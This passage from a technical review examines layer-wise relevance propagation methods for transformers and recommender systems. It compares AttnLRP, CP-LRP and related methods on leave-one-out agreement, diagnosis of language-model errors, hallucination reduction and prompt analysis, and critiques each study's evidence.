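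To test the effect in a network, You and colleagues trained a small attention model on handwritten digits without softmax, which allows queries, keys and values to be multiplied in either order with the same result. AttnLRP's maps for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, and neither set agreed with leave-one-out scores (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both orders, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37, so implementation invariance does not guarantee agreement with those scores.

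The digit experiment shows that the half-and-half split is a convention, because a factor's share depends on how many multiplications lie between it and the output, not on its importance. The experiment doesn't show that two ordinary implementations of the same language model would give different maps, since standard transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which fixes their order.

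### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You et al. also compared the two methods on BERT classifiers for SST (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). They hid one token at a time from the attention layers and correlated the change in the predicted logit with each method's relevance. They also ran two perturbation tests, one perturbing the least relevant tokens first and the other the most relevant first. The gap in the table is the average output in the first test minus the average in the second, so a larger gap is better.

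| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

(Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network.)

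CP-LRP agreed much better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores on SST, but hardly better on IMDB. You et al. write that AttnLRP does better on perturbation tests, though their results only partly support this. On SST, removing the most relevant tokens first lowered the output further with AttnLRP (to an average of 0.05, against 0.22 for CP-LRP). CP-LRP did better when the least relevant tokens were removed first, and on IMDB it did better in both orders.

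You et al. then switched AttnLRP to CP-LRP's treatment of attention in selected layers. On SST, changing only the last six of the 12 layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than changing all 12 did. Among single layers, changing the tenth had the largest effect (0.32). On IMDB, changing roughly the first seven to nine layers worked best, raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, while changing only the last two lowered it to 0.20. They conclude that AttnLRP's treatment of attention does most of its harm in the middle and later layers, but the IMDB results support this only for the middle layers.

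They blame the softmax rule for two reasons. First, equal match scores still produce attention weights, and these receive relevance even if they reflect a default rather than evidence. Second, the rule uses the slope of the softmax at the current scores, which may poorly predict the effect of removing a token. This explanation is plausible, but switching to CP-LRP also removes the equal split of relevance, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

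The small attention example shows how far CP-LRP and AttnLRP can be from leave-one-out scores. If the network can't attend to the first token, all attention goes to the second, and the output rises from 5 to 8. Without the second token, the output falls to 4. The leave-one-out scores are therefore −3 and 1. CP-LRP gives the tokens 3 and 2 because it assumes the attention weights stay the same. AttnLRP gives them about 1.3 and 1 (counting values and keys), so both methods give the first token the wrong sign.

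The correlation and the perturbation test disagree because the correlation compares sizes and signs for one token at a time, while the perturbation test uses only the tokens' ranking and removes many of them together. On IMDB it removes them in blocks of 16. In a long review, removing one word of praise may change little if there are five others, but removing all six changes the prediction. Leave-one-out scores produced a gap of 3.14 on IMDB, less than half that of either LRP method.

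The 0.04 difference between the two methods' gaps on SST is also too small to matter much. Using AttnLRP's rules in just the first layer and CP-LRP's in the other 11 raised the gap to 0.98 and left the correlation at 0.52.

The best way to find out what a model would do without a particular word is to remove the word and run the model again. Doing this for every token in a 20-token sentence takes 21 runs. If that is too slow, CP-LRP approximates the results better than AttnLRP for short texts, but neither method is a good substitute for long ones. AttnLRP is the better choice for studying how a model directs its attention, because CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance. For finding the tokens a prediction depends on most, AttnLRP did better in the grammar test on BERT and Llama, and CP-LRP did better on GPT-2, so it makes sense to try both on a task with a known answer. The leave-one-out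 results come only from BERT and may not hold for larger models.

### Position information

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so transformers need information about each token's position. Some add a learned position vector to the token's vector at the input. Llama and many other recent models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the match score reflects the distance between two tokens.

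Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing methods lose the relevance that belongs to position. When a learned position vector is added to a token vector, their method divides the relevance of each entry in the sum in proportion to what the two vectors contributed. For example, if the token contributes 3 to an entry, the position contributes 1, and the entry has a relevance of 8, the token gets 6 and the position gets 2. Dropping the position's share would break conservation, but no relevance is lost if the user treats the combined vector as the input, as Ali and colleagues did.

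For rotary encoding, PA-LRP assigns half the relevance of the rotated queries and half that of the rotated keys to position in every layer. It then adds up only the positive contributions for each token, so the final map does not decompose the score and can't show evidence against an answer.

Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on a Llama 2 7B model trained to classify IMDB reviews, restoring tokens in order of relevance. PA-LRP scored 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. The relative gain was larger on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B (0.377 against 0.365) and very small for predicting the next word (0.562 against 0.559).

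Part of the improvement comes from how the method adds up relevance. When Bakish and colleagues stopped keeping each layer's positive contributions separate, the IMDB score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

On DeiT, a vision transformer that comes in three sizes, how PA-LRP compared with AttnLRP depended on the order in which patches were removed. When the least relevant patches were removed first, PA-LRP preserved the prediction better in every case, by about 4 points on average for the predicted class. When the most relevant patches were removed first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points. Its maps also matched the outlines of objects slightly better. This is consistent with the pictured maps, where AttnLRP highlights a few patches and PA-LRP covers more of the object. Covering the whole object helps identify background that can be removed with little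 effect on the prediction, but it doesn't necessarily help find the most important patches.

Maps of position relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries an important signal. However, a rotated query or key also contains the token's meaning, so its relevance doesn't isolate the effect of position. Moving a word or patch without changing its content would test this more directly.

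### Alternatives that learn from data

Transformers also forecast time series, and with simulated data, relevance can again be checked against a known answer. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers on simulated systems in which some variables influence others after a delay. They used AttnLRP's rules to measure how much each past value contributed to each forecast, averaged the absolute relevance over many examples, and kept the strongest links. The resulting causal graphs matched the true graphs as well as or better than those from established methods for finding causes in time series.

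Wang and colleagues chose relevance over attention weights because deep layers mix the tokens, so a large weight on one token does not necessarily mean that it had a large effect on the forecast. Their proof that a forecasting model can reveal causal links applies to gradients, and they use LRP as a practical substitute. The proof assumes, among other things, that no hidden variable creates false links and that no variable affects another instantly. On real data, a link with high relevance may therefore show only what the model uses to make its forecast.

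LRP does less well against a method that learns which parts of a model matter. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a score for each internal component, such as an attention head, using pairs of prompts with different correct answers. At each training step, the method chooses a random number k, largely preserves the k components with the highest scores, and shifts the activations of the others towards those from the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its answer to the first prompt. Because k varies, the resulting ranking works for both small and large sets of components.

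The method leads the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark covers 12 combinations of models and tasks, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In Arora and colleagues' own tests on the benchmark, the method significantly outperformed all the baselines, including AttnLRP.

These scores measure how much of the difference between two answers' logits remains when only the top-ranked components keep their original activations. Arora and colleagues point out that the scores have no upper limit, so a very high score for one set of components can hide poor results for another. The comparison also favours their method, because it trains on nearly the same quantity the benchmark measures.

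Unlike a relevance map, the learned scores rank the components that a model needs for a whole task, and they require a set of example pairs and a training run for each task. AttnLRP divides one score for one prompt in a single backward pass. The learned ranking is therefore better for finding which attention heads a model needs for addition, while AttnLRP is more practical for explaining why the model got a particular sum wrong.

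## Diagnosing the errors of language models

A language model's wrong answer may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own logits, so the user has to decide which token to explain. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) looks for the first token at which the answer goes wrong and a better token the model could have written there. It then uses contrastive attribution to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits, which should show what made the model prefer the wrong one.

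A language model's answer alone may not show what caused an error. A model that breaks a rule in the prompt may have given too little weight to the rule or too much to something else, and the answer looks the same in both cases.

### From a wrong answer to a pair of tokens

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the first wrong token. Four large language models each propose one, and a person checks the proposals on which at least two of them agree.
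2. Find an alternative token that puts the answer back on course. The researchers look through the model's ten most probable tokens at that position, then through those of a larger model from the same family. If neither list contains a suitable token, they choose one by hand.
3. Keep the case only if the wrong token's logit is more than 1 higher than the alternative's.
4. Propagate the difference back with AttnLRP and read the relevance map of the prompt and the answer so far.
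5. If the map doesn't explain the error, build an attribution graph, which also shows how relevance passes between the layers.

A logit difference of 1 means that the model assigned the wrong token about 2.7 times the probability of the alternative. Running the model at a lower numerical precision can change the difference by about 0.5, so a difference smaller than that might be noise.

Tan and colleagues applied this method to the failures of small models from the open Qwen3 family on four standard benchmarks. The models had 0.6 billion parameters on MATH and EvalPlus and 4 billion on GAIA2. A clean pair is one that passed the first three steps.

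| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures | With a clean pair | Average input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | acting as an agent with tools such as a calendar | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

On IFEval and GAIA2, the team excluded about two thirds of the failures because it found no alternative that restored a correct answer. On EvalPlus, the team excluded the largest group (43.3%) one step earlier, because it couldn't identify a first wrong token.

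The remaining cases are therefore atypical failures, in which the model could have completed the answer if not for one wrong token. A program built on the wrong plan has no single token whose correction would fix it, and a model that can't solve a problem will fail again a few words after the correction. The results below don't cover these errors, which make up most of the failures on all four benchmarks.

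The choice of alternative matters less. The researchers tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens with the most positive relevance stayed the same.

### A comma that the prompt forbade

In one IFEval example, Qwen3-0.6B was instructed to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style without using commas. It wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The researchers chose "and" as the alternative to the comma, so positive relevance supports the comma and negative relevance supports "and".

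Suppose the comma has a logit of 12 and "and" has a logit of 10. A relevance map might divide the difference of 2 into +2.4 from the words already written, +0.1 from the request for an itinerary and −0.5 from the ban on commas. If the ban had contributed −3 instead, the difference would have been −0.5, and the model would have written "and".

The word "commas" had no negative relevance in the map for Qwen3-0.6B, but it had clearly negative relevance in Qwen3-4B's map for the same text. Tan and colleagues classify the smaller model's error as underweighting a relevant token.

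The paper's appendix describes the same example differently. It credits AttnLRP with assigning high importance to "not allowed" and "commas", whereas the plain gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both descriptions can be true if "commas" had large positive relevance. In that case the model did not overlook the word. Mentioning commas would have made a comma more likely, as if the model had responded to the topic of the instruction but not to the ban. Replacing "commas" with "exclamation marks" could distinguish between the two explanations. If the logit difference stays the same, the model ignored the word, and if it falls, the word had made a comma more likely.

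The opposite error, overweighting an irrelevant token, appears in an EvalPlus task. The function has to list the even digits between a and b, regardless of which is larger. Qwen3-0.6B began its loop with `range(a` instead of `range(min`, which fails when a is larger than b. In the relevance map, the token "(a" in the function's first line strongly supported this choice, but it had much less relevance in Qwen3-8B. The small model seems to have copied the opening of the argument list.

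### Following relevance through the layers

A relevance map shows the total relevance that reaches each input over all paths, while an attribution graph shows the contribution of each path separately. In the small network from the background section, the graph would show x₁ receiving +4 through h₁ and −2 through h₂.

In a transformer, the nodes of the graph are the tokens' vectors after each layer. An ordinary backward pass gives the relevance of each node, but not how much passes from one node to another. To find that, Tan and colleagues store the gradient gⱼ at each vector hⱼ in the upper layer and treat the product hⱼ · gⱼ as a new score, with gⱼ held constant. The relevance that passes from token j in the upper layer to token i in the lower layer is then

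Aⱼᵢ = hᵢ · ∂(hⱼ · gⱼ)/∂hᵢ

where the gradients follow AttnLRP's rules. This takes one backward pass per token in the upper layer, which is slow for long prompts. The team therefore puts several copies of the input into one batch and starts from a different token in each copy. With 252 tokens and Qwen3-0.6B, processing 16 tokens at a time cut the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. With 1,508 tokens the gain was much smaller (6.23 to 3.45 seconds), and batches of eight were faster than batches of 16.

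The full graph has too many connections to read. Pruning removes nodes with a relevance below 0.01 in absolute value, keeps the strongest connections that together carry 85% of the relevance between two layers, and discards everything that no longer leads to the final prediction.

The main example is a prompt that asks the model to repeat the request word for word and then give two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request and should then have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", with a logit difference of 5.25. The relevance map shows strong support for "First" from the same word in the prompt and considerable relevance against it from the brackets and the word "brackets", but it doesn't show why "First" had the higher logit.

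In the graph, the relevance of "First" and that of the brackets grow at a similar rate until layer 16 of 28, where the relevance of the brackets jumps in size from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtakes that of "First". In later layers, "First" makes three large contributions to the final position and the brackets make two, and the total for "First" is larger.

The graph shows where in the network the wrong token became favored over the correct one, but the wording of the prompt could explain why more simply. The model had been copying the prompt word for word and probably continued into the sentence after the request, which begins with "First". Changing "First" to "Now" in the prompt would test this explanation without a graph. The graph is more useful for changing the model itself, because it shows which layers to examine.

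### How often the maps explained the error

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the relevance map alone explained most of the clean cases, while many MATH failures remained unexplained even with a graph. Tan and colleagues show the exact shares only in a chart, but their appendices contain some counts. The map was not enough in 23 (40%) of 57 clean cases from the three benchmarks with short prompts. The tables on agreement between annotators imply that a map or a graph explained 18 of 21 cases on IFEval, 24 of 34 on EvalPlus and only 5 of 16 on MATH. These samples are incomplete, since the percentages of clean pairs imply about 145 cases on the three benchmarks, and Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

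In one unexplained MATH case, the model had to continue "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1 (the true value is about 1.415). All the necessary numbers are in the text, so a relevance map of the text can at best show that the model used them. The mistake is in how the model calculated the power, and Tan and colleagues suggest that finding it would require tracing individual neurons rather than whole token vectors.

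Underweighted relevant tokens were the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In 20 IFEval cases, 70% of the errors showed only this pattern, 5% showed only overweighted irrelevant tokens, and 25% showed both. The proportions were similar when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

These categories depend on how people read the maps, and the two annotators often disagreed. Before discussing their definitions, they chose the same outcome (explained by the map, by the graph or by neither) in 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. Agreement on the pattern of the error was between 39% and 58%. After the discussion, agreement rose to 88% for the outcome and 83% for the pattern, but the paper gives these later figures only for EvalPlus. It gives no agreement figures for GAIA2, whose inputs of over 12,000 tokens must be the hardest to read.

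Annotators can also agree on a wrong diagnosis. They knew which instruction the model had broken. If that instruction had received enough negative relevance, the model would have followed it, so its relevance in a failed case will almost always look too small. The diagnosis "underweighted a relevant token" therefore partly restates the failure. A stricter test would mix in maps from cases where the model followed the instruction, and ask annotators who can't see the answer to tell the failures from the successes.

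AttnLRP also assigns some relevance to biases, so the token maps leave it out. The first tokens of the input tend to collect a lot of relevance, whatever the text is about. Tan and colleagues grey out these special tokens and rescale the colours of the others, so the other tokens can look vivid even if most of the relevance lies elsewhere. In one MATH case, the graph showed that most of the support for the wrong answer came from the first token and hardly any from the written reasoning. Anyone who uses these maps should report how much of the logit difference the coloured tokens account for.

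### Masking, larger models and further training

Tan and colleagues also ran a perturbation test on 60 failures, masking one by one the tokens that most supported the error until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. Both LRP methods succeeded in every case, and the gradient succeeded in 96.7%. AttnLRP did only slightly better than CP-LRP, and the researchers say either would do.

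One suggested use of LRP is to repair prompts by rewriting the few tokens that drive an error. But the masking test of this idea counts any change away from the wrong token as a success, even if the new token is also wrong. The test also has no random baseline, so we don't know how many arbitrary tokens one would have to mask in a 54-token input to get the same effect. And it only covers tokens that supported the error, whereas the most common diagnosis is that a token opposed the error too weakly. A user could test that diagnosis by repeating the neglected instruction just before the answer and checking whether this helps more than repeating another sentence.

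Tan and colleagues then tested the 1.7 and 4 billion parameter versions of Qwen3 on the IFEval examples that Qwen3-0.6B had failed. Most of the logit differences fell, often below zero, which means that the larger models preferred the right token. The relevance of the instructions, which had not been negative in the smallest model, became clearly negative. Where the larger models still failed, the relevance was distributed much as before. The team takes this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons.

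The evidence is weaker than it seems. The relevance values add up roughly to the logit difference, so when the difference falls, relevance has to become more negative somewhere. Only the location of this change is informative, and it occurred in the task description and the answer so far as well as in the instructions. The cases were also ones that the smallest model had failed, so almost any other model would do better on them.

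The same caution applies to their study of Olmo-3-7B-Think, which compared saved versions from different stages of training. They collected IFEval failures after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and followed these cases through 12 later versions. The largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, right after they had selected the failures. Later training on preferences between answers made the relevance more negative again, and reinforcement learning changed little. Collecting a second set of failures from a later version would show how much of the early drop is due to the selection.

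Finally, the researchers looked for types of error in the graphs of the 23 cases that the maps had not explained, but found no clear groups. The largest shifts in relevance mostly occurred between layers 20 and 26 of 28, and the researchers recommend aiming repairs at the last six to eight layers. They have not tried such a repair, and without graphs of the same model's correct answers, it isn't clear whether the late shifts are related to errors.

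### Shifting relevance to reduce hallucinations

One can also try to change relevance, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) does for models that answer questions about images or sounds. Such models sometimes describe objects that aren't there, probably because they rely on the wording of the question and on what usually appears in similar scenes. When LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model for images and text, answered questions about whether an object was present, the image tokens received only 10% of the relevance.

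Their method is called LIME but has nothing to do with the older LIME that queries a model with altered inputs. Before the model writes a token, the method adds small adjustable numbers to the keys and values in all attention layers. It computes the relevance of every input token for the logit of the next output token, then changes the adjustments in seven small steps to minimize

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log sᵢ + λ · D

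Here sᵢ is the softmax of image token i's relevance, taken over all input tokens, and n is the number of image tokens. D measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from their original values, and λ controls how strongly the method penalizes that change. The method discards the adjustments after each token, so the model's weights never change.

On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best competing method reached 87.0%. In free descriptions of images, the share of sentences that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%. However, the share of objects in the picture that LLaVA mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, and saying less can itself reduce mistakes. Two other models made fewer mistakes without this loss.

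The method directly optimizes the image's share of relevance, so the rise in that share (from 10% to 17% for LLaVA) proves little. The best evidence that relevance matters comes from a control experiment in which Allouche and Keshet changed only which tokens gained or lost relevance. They used POPE questions about objects that were present in the image and whose positions they knew.

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
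|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| More on random tokens | 83.4% |
| More on all image tokens | 90.4% |
| Less on all image tokens | 82.7% |
| More on the object in question | 92.1% |
| Less on the object in question | 79.8% |

Using random tokens made no difference, so the improvement doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. The effect is also in the expected direction and is strongest when the method targets the object.

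But the right answer to all of these questions is "yes", so the errors in this experiment are overlooked objects, not invented ones, and a method that simply made the model say "yes" more often would also do well. The full benchmark includes absent objects, so a bias towards "yes" probably doesn't explain the overall gain, but it doesn't include the controls. The published figures are also inconsistent. If every right answer is "yes", an accuracy of 83.2% corresponds to an F1 score of 90.9%, but Allouche and Keshet report 83.1%. Either the test included other questions or they calculated the score in an unusual way.

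Their explanation of the method relies on LRP conserving relevance, so that any gain for the image must come from the text. AttnLRP conserves relevance only approximately, so the optimization could in principle raise the image's share partly by moving relevance into the biases.

The main practical obstacle to using LIME is its slowness. With seven steps per token, it made LLaVA generate text 9.4 times more slowly. The competing method MemVR slowed LLaVA by only 4% and reached 88.5% on the easiest part of POPE, compared with 90.3% for LIME and 83.5% for the unmodified model. LIME also helped less with models that were better to begin with. On the same photographs, it raised average accuracy by 8.1 points for LLaVA, 3.6 for Qwen-VL-Chat and 1.1 for the more recent Qwen2.5-VL.

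A low share of relevance is also not a reliable sign of hallucination in general, as Xu and colleagues' results for translation show.

### Which parts of a prompt shape generated code

Relevance can also show which parts of a long prompt a model uses. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that ask a language model to invent optimization algorithms. A program runs each new algorithm, scores it and puts the best one so far into the next prompt. The prompt also contains a task description, the score of that best algorithm and a short strategy instruction either to refine it or to create a new one.

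The researchers ran AttnLRP from every token of the generated code. For each of these tokens, they took the absolute relevance of all prompt tokens, scaled the values to sum to 1, and averaged the results. The table gives the average relevance per token, in thousandths, for five optimization problems.

| Model | Example code | Strategy instruction | Task description | Earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
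| Qwen3 8B | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.68 | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.88 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.02 | 2.53 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

In the table from Huang and colleagues, the example code ranks first in three models and the strategy instruction in the other three. Where the code ranks first, the task description ranks second, so the results are less uniform than their conclusion that the code and the strategy instruction consistently have the strongest influence. Only the low relevance of the earlier score is consistent across all six models.

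Averaging per token also favours short passages. The strategy instruction is a single sentence. If it has 10 tokens and the example program has 300, the instruction receives about 2.5% of the total relevance in Gemma 3 27B and the program about 31%. The average shows which words count most for their length, but finding the part of the prompt that the output depends on most requires the total. Some of the code's relevance probably comes from copied syntax, such as function names that the new program has to reuse, rather than ideas about optimization. Absolute values hide whether a passage made the generated code more or less likely.

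A search method built on this finding starts from a known good algorithm and gives the model another after every ten attempts. Across 47 test problems and three models, it had the best average rank in five of six comparisons with six existing methods. It did worse without the best example algorithms.

This result shows that good example code helps, but it supports the relevance analysis only indirectly. The new method started from strong algorithms, which for 23 of the problems were the five best on record for that problem, while the competing methods started from a random search. One might therefore have expected the same result without any relevance analysis. A more direct test would shorten or reword each part of the prompt in turn and measure how much the generated code changes.

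Because LRP needs access to the weights, all of these studies explain open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues then tested their search method on other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano. Users of a closed model can similarly form a hypothesis on an open model and test it on the closed one with edited prompts. The hypothesis may not carry over, since the part of the prompt that matters most differs even among the six open models in the table.

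### Choosing which components to change

A circuit is a small set of internal components that produces a particular behaviour. The standard way to find one is activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activation with its value from another prompt and measure how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component, so they often estimate the change by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. If the gradient is 2 and the activation would rise by 0.5, the output should rise by about 1.

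In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) use gradients modified by LRP rules to find neurons that make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without any examples in the prompt. They cite work by Jafari and colleagues (2025) in which such gradients gave better estimates than ordinary ones. For each neuron in the attention heads, they measure how its average activation differs between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none. They multiply this difference by the modified gradient and select the neurons with the largest products.

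The estimates were only a rough guide. Among the 16 neurons with the highest estimates for translation into French in Llama 3.2 3B, some lowered the score of the right word when adjusted. The effects of two neurons in different layers also depended on each other, which estimates made one neuron at a time can't capture.

Ernst and colleagues therefore use the ranking only as a starting point and repeatedly revise which neurons to adjust and by how much. On 12 tasks and three models, adjusting between 1 and 64 neurons was usually enough to make the model perform the task, and often worked as well as including ten examples in the prompt. Much of this success may come from the revisions rather than the LRP ranking. That explanation would fit the results of *Matryoshka Attribution*.

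Pruning makes a model smaller by removing components it hardly needs, and ranking components by their average relevance over a set of examples can help identify them. However, a component with a relevance of +3 on half of the examples and −3 on the other half averages zero, although every answer depends on it. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but a component that matters only for rare inputs will still look dispensable unless the examples include those inputs.

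## Explaining product recommendations

A recommender system chooses among products much as a language model chooses among tokens. It gives each product a score for one customer and shows the products with the highest scores. The explained score is usually that of the top product. The relevance goes to the network's inputs, which may be past purchases, the categories a customer has browsed, profile fields or the pixels of product photographs. (In the literature on recommendation, "relevance" often means how well a product suits a customer, which is a different thing.)

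Researchers have tested LRP far less on product recommendations than on photographs or text. Most of the evidence comes from two small studies, one of product photographs and one of shopping histories.

### Pixels in product photographs

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Explainable Recommendations* (Bharadhwaj, 2018) trains a network to judge from photographs whether two Amazon products are related. The data cover four relations: people who viewed A also viewed B, people who viewed A ended up buying B, people who bought A later bought B, and people bought A and B together. The first two suggest that the products are substitutes, and the last two suggest that they are complements.

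The image network VGG-16 turns each photograph into a list of features. The model then computes a distance between two lists, xᵢ and xⱼ, and converts it into the probability that the products are related:

dᵤ = (xᵢ − xⱼ) M⁽ᵘ⁾ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ

P = 1 / (1 + exp(dᵤ − q))

The weights in table M⁽ᵘ⁾ represent how much each feature matters to user u, and training sets the threshold q. Suppose two shoes differ by 2 in colour and by 1 in shape, and q is 3. For a user with weights of 0.1 for colour and 1 for shape, the distance is 0.1 · 4 + 1 · 1 = 1.4 and the probability is 0.83. For a user with these weights swapped, the distance is 4.1 and the probability is 0.25.

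With the largest weight table, accuracy ranged from 62.2% for digital music bought together to 90.9% for pairs of musical instruments where people viewed one and then bought the other. Training used equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs, so guessing would presumably get about half right. Album covers apparently provide little information about what else people buy, and a relevance map for a pair of digital music products often explains a wrong prediction.

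Bharadhwaj used LRP-epsilon to highlight the pixels in both photographs that supported the predicted relation. The published examples are a pair of cameras and a golf product with three recommendations, whose maps he calls "a little noisy". He also replaced pixels with random values and checked whether the network still predicted the right relation. This perturbation test compares only different values of ε, so it can help a user choose ε. It can't show that LRP found the important pixels, because it doesn't compare LRP with another method or with replacing pixels in a random order.

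A larger gap is that Bharadhwaj gives no rule for the distance layer, although rules for distances exist in anomaly detection. LRP-epsilon divides a weighted sum, whereas this layer multiplies differences between features. He also doesn't specify whether the propagation starts from the distance or the probability. Because a large distance means a poor match, positive relevance would mark what sets two products apart if propagation starts from the distance, but what they have in common if it starts from the probability. Two identical photographs have a distance of zero, which leaves no distance to divide among the features.

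The maps also leave out the user's taste, because it is in the model's weights M⁽ᵘ⁾ and all the relevance is assigned to the two photographs. Such a map could show that the handle of a bag mattered, but not which of the user's earlier purchases made handles important. Bharadhwaj acknowledges that the examples can't show how personal the recommendations are, because they leave out the users' histories.

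### Purchases, categories and biases

Nguyen, Krause and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explanations of Neural Networks in E-Commerce Based on LRP*, used customers' histories to explain recommendations instead. They tested their framework, TransPer, on the recommenders that econda, an e-commerce service provider, maintains for a jewellery shop and an interior design shop. They had 8 sets of customer profiles from the jewellery shop, averaging 524 customers each, and 10 from the interior design shop, averaging 1,004.

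Each recommender has three subnetworks. The first takes general interactions, such as the purchase of a certain product or interest in a category. The second takes personal information unrelated to products. The third is a recurrent network that processes the customer's latest interactions in order. The subnetworks train separately at first, then together as one network. Each can also recommend products on its own.

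The team used LRP-0 and kept the relevance of the biases, which most relevance maps leave out. A neuron k with total zₖ, bias bₖ and relevance Rₖ assigns (bₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ to its bias. Adding up these amounts over all layers gives R_b, and adding up the relevance of the inputs gives Rₓ, so that

score = Rₓ + R_b

The biases are the same for every customer, but their relevance varies because it also depends on how the customer's data activate the neurons. Nguyen and colleagues built three measures on this division. Two of them, Rₓ⁺ and Rₓ⁻, are the sums of the positive and negative input relevances.

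individuality = Rₓ / (Rₓ + R_b)

certainty = Rₓ / Rₓ⁺ if Rₓ > 0, or Rₓ / Rₓ⁻ if Rₓ < 0

diversity = the largest value of |(r − mᵣ) / mᵣ| over all inputs

In the last formula, r is the relevance of one input and mᵣ is the average relevance of the others. The team also calculated diversity separately for positive and negative relevances, and the figures below use only the positive ones.

Suppose a product has a score of 0.8, its four inputs have relevances of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, and the biases have a relevance of 0.1. The input relevances sum to 0.7, so individuality is 0.7/0.8 = 0.88, which means the customer's data account for 88% of the score. The positive relevances sum to 0.9, and the negative relevance cancels 22% of that, so certainty is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The first input has a relevance of 0.7 and the other positive inputs average 0.1, so diversity is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.1 = 6.

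The measures capture less than their names suggest. An individuality of 1 means that the bias relevances add up to zero, not that the customer received an unusual recommendation. A network without biases would give every customer an individuality of 1. Certainty measures how little the inputs contradict each other, so a product with a very low score can still have a certainty of 1. Diversity is high when one input dominates, which is nearly the opposite of the word's usual meaning. However, if only one input has positive relevance, the paper sets diversity to 0, the same value as when all inputs matter equally.

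Nguyen and colleagues suggest measuring individuality when a shop sells clothes for men and women but has trained its recommender mostly on data from men. The biases might then lead it to recommend men's products to women, and individuality would be further from 1 for women than for men. The example is hypothetical, but a shop could easily check for this problem.

The sign of the score before the final layer's output function also needs checking. The recommenders return scores between 0 and 1, and the paper doesn't name the function that produces them. With the common sigmoid function, contributions of 2 and −3 add up to −1, which becomes a score of 0.27. Dividing 0.27 in proportion to the contributions gives the first input −0.54 and the second +0.81, so the input that lowered the score appears to support it. Dividing the −1 instead gives the correct signs.

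### Which rule found the decisive input

To choose a propagation rule, the team removed each input in turn and noted which removal changed the top product's score the most. They then counted how often each rule gave that input the highest relevance. On the recurrent networks, the standard rule (LRP-0) did so 98.0% of the time, compared with 95.6% for LRP-epsilon, 90.8% for LRP-gamma, 77.2% for LRP-alpha-beta and 50.4% for a rule they call non-negative. On the feedforward subnetworks, LRP-0 did so every time.

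This is the opposite of the usual advice for photographs, where LRP-0 is too noisy to use in every layer. The test suits LRP-0 because, in a ReLU network, the rule gives the exact effect of removing an input as long as no neuron switches on or off. These recommendation networks are also probably much shallower than an image classifier. Evidence against a product matters in a ranking too, so a rule that ignores negative contributions is at a disadvantage.

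The ranking of the rules is more reliable than the exact percentages. The team tried the parameter values 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and reported the best combination for each rule, so the figures for the adjustable rules are best cases. LRP-alpha-beta requires α and β to differ by 1, but no two of these values do, and the paper doesn't explain how the team handled this. LRP-epsilon becomes LRP-0 as ε shrinks, so a value below 0.01 would probably have eliminated the difference between their results.

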